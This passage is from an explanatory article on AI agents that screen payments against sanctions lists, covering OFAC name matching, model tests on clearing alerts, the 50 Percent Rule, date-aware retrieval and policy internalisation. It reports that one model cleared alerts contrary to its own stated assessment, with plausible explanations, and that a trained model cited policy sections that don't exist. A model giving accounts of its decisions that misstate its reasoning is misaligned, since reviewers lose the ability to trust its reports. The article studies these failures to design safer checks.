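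The earlier version was closer to a flowchart. If only one of two or more names matched, such as the surname, the user generally did not have a valid match. If there were several similarities, the user was told to call OFAC's hotline. Now a partial name match is one consideration among several, and OFAC states that it does not confirm matches or false positives. A program that still follows the old flowchart would automatically clear surname-only alerts and refer difficult cases to OFAC, which no longer decides them. The company must decide for itself, and it is still strictly liable if it is wrong.

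An alert is also harder to clear when the list entry has only a common name, because the reviewer has little to compare. OFAC is adding details such as birth dates and nationalities to older entries, which the U.S. Treasury expects will reduce the screening burden on banks. According to Willkie, the 84 removals in July 2026 included parties sanctioned more than 20 years ago whose entries had too little information for effective screening.

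### Language models against a date rule

Huyut also tested whether language models can clear alerts safely. The test used a 291-word policy that allowed a program to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed party. That evidence had to be either a birth date that conflicted with every date on the entry or a name that differed from every name and alias on it. Small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month or one wrong digit in the day, did not count as conflicts, and spelling variants counted as the same name. A difference in nationality was not enough to clear an alert.

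Huyut compared three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, with simple rules written in code. The most useful rule cleared an alert if the birth dates conflicted under the policy and passed all other alerts to a human reviewer. Each model received the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry, and had to assess the name and the date separately before deciding.

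The table gives the results for alerts from the letters-only version. The miss rate is the share of listed customers with a correct alert whom the method cleared. The last column leaves out some faulty test cases that Huyut found after the main analysis.

| Method | Innocent customers sent to review, per 1,000 | Miss rate, all cases | Miss rate, faulty cases removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send every alert to review | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
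| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

A stricter rule, which sent a customer to review only if the birth date matched exactly, missed 49 percent of the listed people, because Huyut had given half of them a slightly different birth date. The stricter rule didn't save any work, as it also sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to review.

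For a million customers, the date rule would send 24,400 innocent people to review, and the models would send between about 600 and 16,900. At 15 minutes per review, that would be 6,100 hours of work for the date rule and 150 for the best model. A real bank would probably have far fewer alerts per customer, because Huyut's artificial population was small relative to the list.

The models' advantage over the date rule might also be smaller in practice. Most of it came from customers to whom Huyut gave the same birth date as a listed person and a similar but different surname. A model can clear these customers by judging that the surnames are different, which the date rule can't do. In a real bank, few innocent customers will share a similar name and a full birth date with someone on the list. Models would be more useful for entries with only a birth year or no date, but Huyut's list left out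 people without a recorded date.

### The error that reversed the safety result

Before running the models on the test data, Huyut registered a definition of "safe enough". A model would pass if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points above the date rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and all three models did.

But the date rule should have sent every listed customer to review, because Huyut had meant to give each one either a correct birth date or a small discrepancy that the policy tolerates. Huyut traced all of the rule's misses to one mistake in the code that generated the customers. When changing one digit of the day produced an impossible day or one above 28, the code set the day to 18. A birth date of 30 March could therefore become 18 March, which the policy treats as a conflict.

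This affected 21 of the 1,200 listed customers, 20 of whom had a correct alert. The date rule cleared these 20, as the policy required, but the test counted them as misses. The models sent nearly all of them to review, against the policy, and the test counted those decisions as correct. Without these cases, the date rule missed none of the remaining 1,097 people, while the models missed 17, 21 and 24. The models' miss rates could plausibly be as much as 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule's, so none of the models passed.

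Anyone testing a screening system can use the same check. If the test data is designed so that a simple rule should make no mistakes, any mistake it makes points to a fault in the data. Huyut's pilot had already included two faulty customer records, which gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8 percent, but Huyut did not investigate them at the time.

The three models failed for different reasons. Of the 21 people whom deepseek-v4.1-flash missed, 18 had dates that it wrongly called conflicting. In 11 of its 17 misses, gemma-4-31b treated a variant of a name as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, qwen3.8-flash-next cleared the alert even though its own description of the name and date required a review. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

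Huyut suggests letting code compare the dates and using a model only to judge the name. A program could also reject any decision that contradicts the model's own assessment. Together, these two changes could have prevented up to 18 of deepseek's misses, 23 of qwen's and 6 of gemma's, but Huyut did not test this combination. Larger models, or the same models with step-by-step reasoning turned on, might do better. Human spot checks should concentrate on the alerts the model cleared, since nobody else will look at them.

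The clearing rule also has to fit the way the system raises alerts. When Huyut added embeddings, the date rule's miss rate rose to 3.5 percent because the rule cleared any alert with a letter score below 85, including those for many of the listed people whom only the embeddings had found.

Even a perfect clearing step would have missed the 83 people who never raised an alert, and the best model missed 17 more. Difficult spellings are much more common in Huyut's data than among most companies' customers, but a company with many Turkish customers should probably improve its name matching before it works on how it clears alerts.

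### Speed and company names

Language models are too slow to compare every payee with a whole list. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, the larger models took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair, while letter-based methods handled 400 pairs in about 0.007 seconds. At 0.45 seconds per pair, comparing one payee with Huyut's 7,103 entries one after another would take 53 minutes.

The models were much more accurate, though, with 92 percent fewer false positives and 11 percent more true matches than the best letter-based method. The test used company names and addresses from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, and another language model had proposed most of the difficult variants. The results therefore provide little evidence about accuracy on Arabic or Russian personal names.

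Allen and Hatfield also tried a cascade that sends only uncertain pairs to a model. It accepts exact matches immediately. It then calculates a letter-based score for the other pairs, rejects those below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends the rest to the model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with almost no change in accuracy. An agent that pays invoices could use a similar arrangement, but the lower cut-off needs the most care because the system never rechecks rejected pairs. For example, a name in Cyrillic scores zero against its Latin spelling under the first formula above if the two have no characters in common.

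### Matching full records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the same kind of judgement. The released dataset contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, each labelled by whether both records describe the same person, company or other entity. A program picked out pairs with similar names or identifiers, and OpenSanctions' analysts compared them side by side. About a third of the labels followed automatically from the analysts' decisions. For instance, when analysts merged two records of a politician, the system also merged the matching records of the offices that politician had held. These extra pairs are all matches, and they raise every method's score somewhat.

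The researchers compared a rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production with several language models, the newest of them from late 2025. The matcher combined 18 measurements, such as the similarity of names and whether dates and identifiers agreed. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found):

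F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The miss rate is 100 percent minus recall. The table shows the models without any optimisation of their prompts.

| Method | F1 | Claimed matches that were wrong | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 15.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
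| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 0.9% | 8.0% |

Every model here has a higher F1 score than the rule-based matcher, but none has a lower miss rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has a clearly higher F1 than the matcher but misses almost 14 times as many true matches. F1 gives the two kinds of error similar importance, but in sanctions screening a miss can be a violation, while a false match leads to an extra review. A company that chose a system by its F1 score could end up making more forbidden payments than before. GPT-4o's miss rate is only 0.3 points higher than the matcher's, and it saves so many reviews that some companies would reasonably prefer to use it as a second step, with people checking a sample of what it clears.

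The rule-based matcher's errors were mostly false matches. For example, it gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different fathers and national identification numbers. The researchers had set its threshold at only 0.15 to catch nearly every true match. The newer matching model described in OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* is designed for a threshold of 0.7.

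Most of the language models' errors involved names in different scripts or small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart. The models were prompted to look for conflicts between the records, which may have led them to give typing errors too much weight. Huyut saw the same problem with dates in deepseek-v4.1-flash, even though such discrepancies were not conflicts under the written policy.

OpenSanctions has since tried using two models for its own records. One decides whether two records match, and the other looks for reasons that decision might be wrong. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case from OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), two records of deputy councillors in Austria had a conventional matching score of 0.97, which favoured merging them. The language model rejected the merge because one record was for the village of Schlins and the other for Schruns.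 The models also make odd mistakes, such as treating it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

A company could use the same arrangement for alerts, with the second model looking for reasons not to clear them. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The company should measure how often both wrongly clear the same listed person.

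### The 50 Percent Rule

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company can be blocked solely because of its owners, and even perfect name matching can't find such a company. Whether the rule applies can depend on indirect ownership, which is easy to miscalculate.

Suppose A and B are both on the SDN List. A owns 50 percent of company X, X owns 30 percent of company Y, and B owns 20 percent of Y. Neither company is on a list, but both are blocked under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which covers any entity owned 50 percent or more in total by blocked persons. X is blocked because A owns half of it, so X's full 30 percent stake in Y counts, and B's 20 percent brings the total to 50 percent. An investor who multiplied the shares along the chain would count A's interest in Y as only 15 percent (50% × 30%), add B's 20 percent to get 35 percent, and could wrongly conclude that Y is not blocked.

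The result is different under OFAC's rule. A owns 50 percent of X, so X is itself blocked and its whole stake in Y counts. Blocked persons therefore own 30 + 20 = 50 percent of Y, which makes Y blocked too. An agent that paid an invoice from Y would break the law, even though a search for Y's name finds nothing.

In general, if w(i, j) is the share of company j that i owns directly, then company j is blocked when

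Σ w(i, j) ≥ 50%, adding up over every blocked owner i

A program can apply this in repeated passes:

1. Start with the persons on the SDN List.
2. For each company, add up the shares that blocked persons own directly.
3. Mark the company as blocked if the total is at least 50 percent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting newly blocked companies as owners, until a pass finds no more.

In the example, the first pass finds X and the second finds Y.

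OFAC's examples confirm the method. In the simplest, a blocked person owns 50 percent of Entity A, which owns 50 percent of Entity B. OFAC considers Entity B blocked because the person indirectly owns 50 percent of it, not the 25 percent that multiplying the stakes would give. In another, the blocked person owns 50 percent of Entity A and 10 percent of Entity B, and Entity A owns 40 percent of Entity B. Entity B is blocked because the 10 and 40 percent stakes add up to 50 percent, whereas multiplying through Entity A would give a total of 30 percent.

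Multiplying stakes can also lead to a company being blocked by mistake. Suppose A is blocked and owns 40 percent of X and 30 percent of Y, X owns 50 percent of Y, and no other owner is blocked. Multiplying puts A's share of Y at 40% × 50% + 30% = 50%, which would be enough to block Y. But X is not blocked, because A owns less than half of it, so X's stake in Y doesn't count and blocked persons own only 30 percent of Y.

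A small error in the ownership data can change the answer. If B sells one percentage point of Y, the total falls to 49 percent and the rule no longer applies. The company therefore needs to know the date of each ownership figure, as it does for each rule. It also has to screen the owners' names, not only the payee's. If B appears in a company register under a spelling that raises no alert, the program counts only X's 30 percent and lets the payment to Y through.

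OFAC urges companies to look into who owns the entities in a transaction. If ownership records are missing or incomplete, the program should report the result as unknown and send it to a person, because a total that omits some owners could be too low. The calculation applies only to OFAC's rule. Other ownership rules, including the suspended Affiliates Rule if it returns, need their own tests.

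## Showing the model the current rules by retrieval

Once a company has identified a payee and its owners, the agent still needs to know what the rules allow. For example, a licence may permit a payment to a blocked company, but only under certain conditions. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, puts the relevant rule text in the model's input. It suits regulations, licences and guidance, but the company still needs to screen payees against lists of names.

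Suppose a US company wants to buy Lukoil's international business, and its agent is about to send an offer on 5 September 2026. OFAC's General License 131 permits such negotiations, and version I is in force that day. A retrieval program would find it in five steps:

1. Split each rule document into passages.
2. Store each passage in an index with its embedding, its validity period and the country whose law it belongs to.
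3. When the agent is about to act, discard every passage that is not in force or does not apply.
4. Rank the remaining passages by how closely they fit the case.
5. Place the best few in the model's input, each with its source, version and dates.

If a program splits a licence into 300-word passages, one passage may contain the permission and the next its exceptions, and the search may find only the permission. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese service that splits official documents by article, so that no passage mixes two articles with different effective dates. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) search short passages of German law but give the model the whole section that each one comes from.

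The date in step 3 should be the day the agent sends the payment, not the day a manager approved it, and should come from the computer's clock or the payment order rather than from the model. The program should also repeat the search before each action. Otherwise, on a long task, the model may still be using passages in the afternoon that the program fetched in the morning.

### Why the filter comes before the ranking

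Similarity search can hardly distinguish successive versions of a rule because their embeddings are so close together, as Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) explain in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*. For example, article 219 of the French tax code kept its number while the standard corporate tax rate it set fell from 33⅓ percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2019, 28 percent in 2020, 26.5 percent in 2021 and 25 percent from 2022.

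Suppose the index holds ten versions of the Lukoil licence, all equally similar to the agent's question, and the search keeps the six best passages. The version in force has a 60 percent chance of being among them. If the program removes expired versions only after the search, it finds no valid licence in the other 40 percent of searches, and the agent may refuse to send a lawful offer. If it never removes them, the model always gets at least five expired versions. If it removes them before the search, the current version takes one of the six places and leaves five for other relevant rules.

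Some systems keep outdated text but rank it lower. Wang and colleagues rejected this approach because other signals, such as a close match in wording, can outweigh the penalty.

The document that ends a rule can also be hard to find by searching for the rule. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a search about a software vulnerability ranked the release note announcing the fix 420th out of 2,300 documents, because the note used different words. A search for one of the Iran licences that OFAC suspended in August 2026 could miss the suspension notice in the same way. When the notice arrives, the company should therefore link it to the licence and change the licence's validity period.

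If the program misreads an expiry date, filtering removes the right passage completely, whereas a ranking error would only move it down. In Wang and colleagues' system, people review the extracted dates and other fields, and a field can exclude a document only if the program is confident enough in that field's value. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes its filters one at a time, and if that fails, it does not give an unsupported answer. This is reasonable for a service that answers questions, but an agent that moves money should never relax the in-force filter and should instead stop and ask a person.

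Selecting passages by date can also leave out transitional provisions, such as the 30-day grace period for chips already on their way when the November 2026 rule took effect. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested this on Korean law. For one statute, a search of current versions found 25 percent of the required provisions, and selecting versions by date found 50 percent. A method that also read the addenda to the law found all the required provisions in each of 12 years. But only two provisions were required each year, and the paper's rule of thumb for including addenda had a recall of just 52 percent. It's safer for the company to link each transitional provision to the section it modifies when loading the rule.

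### Tests on amended and repealed law

Prior and colleagues ran the test closest to an agent's situation. They used a language model to write questions about German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 it produced. Of these, 115 concerned legal changes that took effect after the training data of two older models ended. For instance, since January 2025 a German tenant has been able to object by email to the termination of a lease. Before that, the law required a signed letter.

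The table shows the share of answers to these 115 questions that received full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version of the law. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample.

| Source of the rules | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
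| Memory | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Filter by date, then rank by similarity | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so getting 40 percent right from memory is no better than guessing. About half of the answers that used retrieval received full marks for legal reasoning, while none of those from memory did. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions. Web search is a poor substitute for a dated collection of rules. On separate questions about past law, it did much worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones.

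Cymbler and colleagues found a much larger gap using 209 questions about French tax law. On average, 11 models answered 3.0 percent correctly from memory, 2.7 percent with the current text of the right article, and 98.3 percent when a search supplied the version for the date in the question. The first two figures are low by design, because the researchers had dropped every question that any model could answer from memory in earlier trials, and the current text lacks the right number for 208 of the 209 questions. The third figure is more informative because it shows that a search can find the right version and that models can then read the number from it. But 84 percent of the questions named the article, which made the search easier.

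*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested whether models can apply a rule to facts, which is harder than reading off a number. The models had to decide 1,670 cases from Thai courts under the law in force at the time. When 13 open-weight models read today's text instead, their average score fell by 0.25 points out of 10 where the law had since changed and by 0.79 where it no longer existed. Amendments that altered only the wording made no difference to the score, while those that changed the rule at issue lowered it by 0.45 points.

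The models cited nearly the same sections in both conditions, even when the rule had changed. A reviewer who checks only the section number therefore won't notice that an agent has read the wrong version. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that an answer can be perfectly faithful to the retrieved text but wrong about the law on the date in question. Testers should check the version separately, and the system should record it. For example, *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that searches only published, current documents and logs the version number of each one an agent reads.

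The search was often the weak point in the Thai tests. It found the sections the court had relied on only 48 percent of the time when it covered the law in force at the time, and 40 percent when it covered today's text. Four of the smaller models never used the search tool. A company should have a program run the search before every action, so that the model can't skip it.

Retrieval added less for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with the search tool, the highest score of any model. But the court decisions go back to 1949, so the model could have learned much of this law in training, unlike a rule that a government published last week.

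Wang and colleagues compared their own service with Google's hosted file search on 200 questions, using about 73,000 Chinese official documents. Their service scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's scored 88.1. The systems also used different models and indexes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filters helped. Up to 4 points of the 9.6-point gap come from eight questions for which Google's service returned an empty answer or one without citations. Another seven of its answers were entirely wrong, despite citing an average of 13 documents. One gave a district's allowance for certain doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

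### ARIA, the name-screening agent at TikTok Pay

ARIA, the agent that He and colleagues built for TikTok Pay in 2025, retrieves rules that the company's compliance staff provide. Each item in its store is marked as valid, potentially outdated or superseded. It also has the date staff added it and the date they last confirmed it or its status last changed.

When staff add a rule, ARIA searches for similar items and a language model compares them. In one example, an expert allows small spelling differences in romanised Chinese names, such as Zhang and Zang, if other details match closely. ARIA then marks an older exact-match rule as superseded and links it to the new one. If the relationship between two rules is unclear, ARIA prompts staff to clarify it. This is sensible for informal guidance, but for official rules, the publisher's own documents should determine whether one replaces another.

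ARIA ranks the items by multiplying three numbers:

score = status × e^(−δ × age) × relevance

The status is 1 for a valid item, 0 for a superseded one and a set weight for a potentially outdated one. Age is the time since the item was last confirmed, and δ determines how quickly the score falls with age. A superseded item always scores 0, so the status works partly as a filter.

He et al. tested ARIA on the 11,846 TikTok Pay alerts. They limited how many questions it could ask the staff, and gave the fine-tuned model and a fixed retrieval store an equivalent amount of guidance before the test. The table shows each method's sensitivity (the share of true matches it found) at four question limits.

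| Method | Model | 50 questions | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ARIA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fixed retrieval store | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ARIA | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the table, the fixed retrieval store scored much higher than fine-tuning, but it used GPT-4o, while the fine-tuning baseline used Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and weaker model. The only fair comparison with fine-tuning is within Qwen2.5-7B, where ARIA reached 0.84 and fine-tuning 0.70 at the highest limit. ARIA missed 25 of the 156 true matches, and the fine-tuned model missed 47. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because ARIA could choose its questions and learn throughout the test, while the fine-tuned model stayed fixed.

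None of these systems was good enough to work alone. With GPT-4o and 1,000 questions, ARIA missed 17 true matches and wrongly flagged about 2,300 of the 11,690 false matches. With no limit on questions, it asked 3,121, about one for every four alerts, and still missed nine people. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the differences between methods are more useful than the absolute scores.

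He and colleagues also tested ARIA with parts removed, limiting it to 100 questions. Without the time-aware ranking, it found the same 130 true matches and wrongly flagged about 100 more alerts, a change of less than one percentage point. Without the step that resolves conflicts between rules, it missed five more matches and wrongly flagged about 345 more alerts. In this test, at least, tracking which rules had replaced which helped more than favouring recently confirmed ones.

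### How a recency score can bury an old rule

A score that falls with age can also hide law that is still in force. Suppose the score halves for every year since a rule was last confirmed, and nobody has confirmed either of two valid rules since they were added. A ten-year-old rule that fits the case closely can then rank below a month-old notice about a different subject.

| Rule | Relevance | Age factor | Score | Score if confirmed yesterday |
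| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year-old rule | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |
| Month-old notice | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The notice scores more than 300 times as high as the rule that governs the case. If the search keeps only a few passages, a handful of recent notices could leave no room for the old rule.

The last column shows the fix. Whenever the company checks its copy against the source and finds that a rule is still in force, it should reset the confirmation date, even if the text hasn't changed for decades. ARIA relies on human feedback for this confirmation, so a rule that staff rarely discuss would gradually drop in rank.

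If the company checks official rules daily, the age factor is almost the same for all of them and no longer affects the ranking. The company might as well remove the factor and raise an alarm when a rule has gone too long without a check. A score that falls with age makes more sense for past cases and informal advice, which have no expiry date.

### Choosing a policy from an editable tree

A company with many written policies can also have a model choose the right one by category. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies on content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance in a tree with 85 nodes, 73 of which are leaves, each with its own policy and set of labels. A small model starts at the top and picks one branch at a time until it reaches a leaf, then reviews the agent's proposed action under that leaf's policy. Operators can edit the tree without retraining the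 model.

The system has to be told which law or company policy governs a compliance review, and each request leads to one leaf. A payment that has to comply with both US and EU sanctions would therefore need two requests.

The tree reached the right leaf in 93.1 percent of 1,000 test cases. Choosing from all 73 leaves in a single step was correct 92.4 percent of the time, so the tree had no clear advantage in accuracy. In a smaller test, choosing a policy through the tree and reviewing the case took 205 milliseconds on average, compared with 725 milliseconds with every policy in one prompt.

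In that smaller test's 41 compliance cases, the model found the right policy every time but judged only 18 cases correctly. It judged 33 correctly when the prompt contained all 73 policies, even though most of that text was irrelevant. The model has only about 2 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

Hu and colleagues also edited the rules without retraining the model. In one case they cut a company's data retention limit from 90 days to 30, which made six previously lawful actions unlawful. The model gives two outputs, and one correctly changed to "unsafe" for all six while the other still labelled them compliant. After the researchers added a new level of categories to the tree, the model found the right leaf for only 22 of 50 cybersecurity cases, down from 40.

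In this design, the gate that allows or blocks an action doesn't read the leaf's policy. Adding a new sanctions rule to a leaf would therefore change the model's assessment of a payment but not whether the payment goes through. Anyone adapting the design for sanctions would have to connect the gate to the leaf's policy.

### Whether the model obeys what it reads

Retrieval lets a company update the rules an agent uses quickly, without retraining the model. The company adds the passages of a new rule to the index and updates the end date of a rule that no longer applies. The agent's next search uses the new version, so most of the delay comes from collecting and approving the change. The agent can also cite the passage it used, so a reviewer can compare it with the official text.

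But the model can still misapply the text or ignore it. Even when Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the sections of law the court had relied on in the prompt, proprietary models reached the court's verdict in only 72 to 92 percent of their answers, and open-weight models in 39 to 79 percent. Most payments are simpler than these court cases, but an agent that made hundreds of payments a day could break the law often even with a much lower error rate.

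Agents also sometimes break a policy that is in their prompt, and an attacker may tamper with the stored text. Retrieval can give the model an accurate description of the permitted set C(t, s), but it can't stop the model from choosing an action outside that set. Retrieval can help an agent plan and explain lawful actions, but a company needs a separate check to block unlawful ones.

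## Training the rules into the model

A company can also train its rules into the agent, so that the agent follows them without reading them each time. Researchers call this internalising a policy. If M is the model, q a request and P the written policy, the aim is

M_trained(q) ≈ M(q, P)

In other words, the trained model without the text should act as the original model would with the text.

The most direct method is context distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. One copy, the teacher, reads the policy with each request, while the other copy, the student, sees only the request. As Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Doc-to-LoRA*, training minimises the divergence between their answers y:

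KL = Σ p_teacher(y | q, P) × ln [ p_teacher(y | q, P) / p_student(y | q) ]

If the teacher refuses a forbidden payment 95 percent of the time and the student refuses it 60 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. It falls to 0 when the student also refuses 95 percent of the time. The student still makes the forbidden payment in the other 5 percent of cases, because it has learned the teacher's mistakes too. To make the student better than the teacher, developers have to train it on answers they know to be correct.

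The main reason to train the rules into the model is to shorten the prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that the policies of commercial assistants are about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, while a typical user request has 50 to 200. An agent with a 50,000-token policy in its prompt that made 200 payments an hour would process at least 10 million tokens of policy every hour.

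### CAP-CPT and TriMPI

Two papers from October 2025, by overlapping teams at the University of Illinois and Amazon, tested internalisation on policies with many conditions. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial policies with nested conditions, like a baggage allowance that depends on both the passenger's membership level and the cabin. They replaced each policy in the prompt with an identifier, such as "#P12301", and trained the model to follow the policy when given only the identifier.

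The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, each showing a request, the reasoning and the correct tool calls. On policies with five tasks and conditions nested three deep, the model Qwen-3-32B completed 53 percent of requests with the policy in its prompt. Without the policy in its prompt, it completed 1 percent after training on 1,000 examples and 36 percent after training on 30,000.

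The researchers' own method, CAP-CPT, adds a stage before the worked examples. A language model sorts the policy's rules into facts, required behaviours, simple conditions and complex conditions, then writes training text to suit each type. For facts, it writes paraphrases and questions with answers. For conditions, it simulates cases that require applying the rule. A single policy can require up to 125,000 simulated cases. The model being trained then learns to predict every token of this text, a step called continued pretraining. With CAP-CPT, Qwen-3-32B completed 16 percent of requests after 1,000 worked examples and 47 percent after 30,000. When the examples used the model's own reasoning instead of reasoning written by the researchers, it completed 58 percent, slightly more than with the policy in its prompt.

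Training helped a weaker model, Qwen-2.5-32B, far more. It completed 1 percent of the same requests with the policy in its prompt, but 85 percent after the full training.

The results on τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks, were weaker. Qwen-3-32B succeeded on 27.0 percent of tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 28.7 percent after CAP-CPT. These figures are consistent with 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks, and each comes from a single run, so the gain over prompting may be due to chance. The input was 34.8 percent shorter, compared with up to 97.3 percent on the artificial policies.

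TriMPI, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, handles policies for tasks that involve images. It has three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on sequences that contain the policy, a request, the reasoning and the answer.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, without the policy.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each request several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

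In the third stage, the model makes half of its attempts with the policy in its prompt, which produces more correct attempts to learn from. Training then treats that half as if the policy had not been in the prompt.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, on two sets of tasks. ClevrPolicy has decision trees six levels deep about pictures of simple shapes, with conditions given either in text alone or with example images. GTAPolicy has 24 rules for choosing among 13 tools. The table shows scores in percent, using the better of two TriMPI variants for each task.

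| Task | Small model, policy in prompt | Small model, supervised examples | Small model, TriMPI | Claude 4 Sonnet, policy in prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClevrPolicy, text | 13.2 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 90.1 |
| ClevrPolicy, images | 5.7 | 14.3 | 85.0 | 77.8 |
| GTAPolicy | 21.5 | 54.5 | 81.1 | 56.0 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement over supervised examples. Removing the policy from the prompt also cut prompt tokens by up to 93.9 percent and prompt processing time by up to 85.7 percent. But on the text version of ClevrPolicy, giving the policy to a stronger model would have worked better.

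A company that trains a policy into the model can make it perform worse by also keeping the text in the prompt as a precaution. Doing so lowered one TriMPI variant's scores on all three tasks, from 65.9 to 35.2 percent on the text version of ClevrPolicy, from 84.7 to 69.9 percent on the image version and from 81.1 to 66.8 percent on GTAPolicy.

### When the rule changes

Forbidden payments can go out while a company waits for its model to be retrained. Meanwhile, the company can put the new rule in the prompt. Both teams tested this by changing part of a policy after training and giving the model the changes in its prompt. For TriMPI, the table shows the best variant on each task.

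| Task | Original policy, no text in prompt | Changed policy, new rules in prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClevrPolicy, text | 77.8% | 59.4% |
| ClevrPolicy, images | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| GTAPolicy | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The stopgap worked on one task and lowered the score on each of the others by about 18 points. The trained model still did much better on the changed policies than the untrained one, which scored between 6.6 and 19.4 percent, but the untrained model had followed written policies poorly from the start.

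Before training, Qwen-3-32B was good at following changed or new policies, but training destroyed much of that ability. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the model with changes to part of the policy it was trained on and with a complete new policy in the prompt. The table shows the best result across the amounts of training data they tried.

| Text in the prompt | Untrained model | Supervised examples only | CAP-CPT |
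| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to part of the policy | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| A complete new policy | 53% | 2% | 8% |

The second row is more worrying, because the model was given everything it needed. Success with a new policy stayed between 5 and 8 percent however many worked examples CAP-CPT used. Yet the model's score on a general test of instruction-following barely changed from its original 44 percent. A company that checked its retrained agent only with general benchmarks would not have noticed that the agent could no longer follow new rules.

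The damage may be smaller if the training includes changed policies, which neither team's main experiments did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies of how models respond to text that contradicts what they have learned. In one, models kept their trained answer 47 percent of the time, and in the other they followed the text 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the prompt. The second study used fluent passages, whereas legal amendments often replace only a few words in a numbered paragraph, so giving an agent the full amended rule is probably safer than giving it the amendment alone.

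Training can also make an agent's decisions harder to audit. When Liu, Wang and colleagues increased the number of worked examples from 1,000 to 30,000, the CAP-CPT model's success at the tasks rose from 16 to 47 percent, but its score on questions about its policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. The TriMPI model sometimes based its reasoning on sections of the policy that didn't exist. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a trained agent's account of which rule it applied.

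### When a rule is deleted

An agent should also stop applying a rule that has ended. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with guard models, which read a conversation and a list of rules and label the conversation safe or unsafe. For each unsafe conversation, the researchers deleted from the prompt only the rules that the conversation broke, so the correct label became "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned to apply written policies, did so in only 36 percent. A payment agent that also failed to change its verdicts could keep refusing to pay people after OFAC had taken them off its sanctions list, even with the current list in its prompt.

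DynaGuard-8B and Qwen3-4B differ in size as well as training, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. But DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77 percent. Both results suggest that DynaGuard-8B had partly learned what violations usually look like and where they appear in a list, instead of learning to read the rules it was given.

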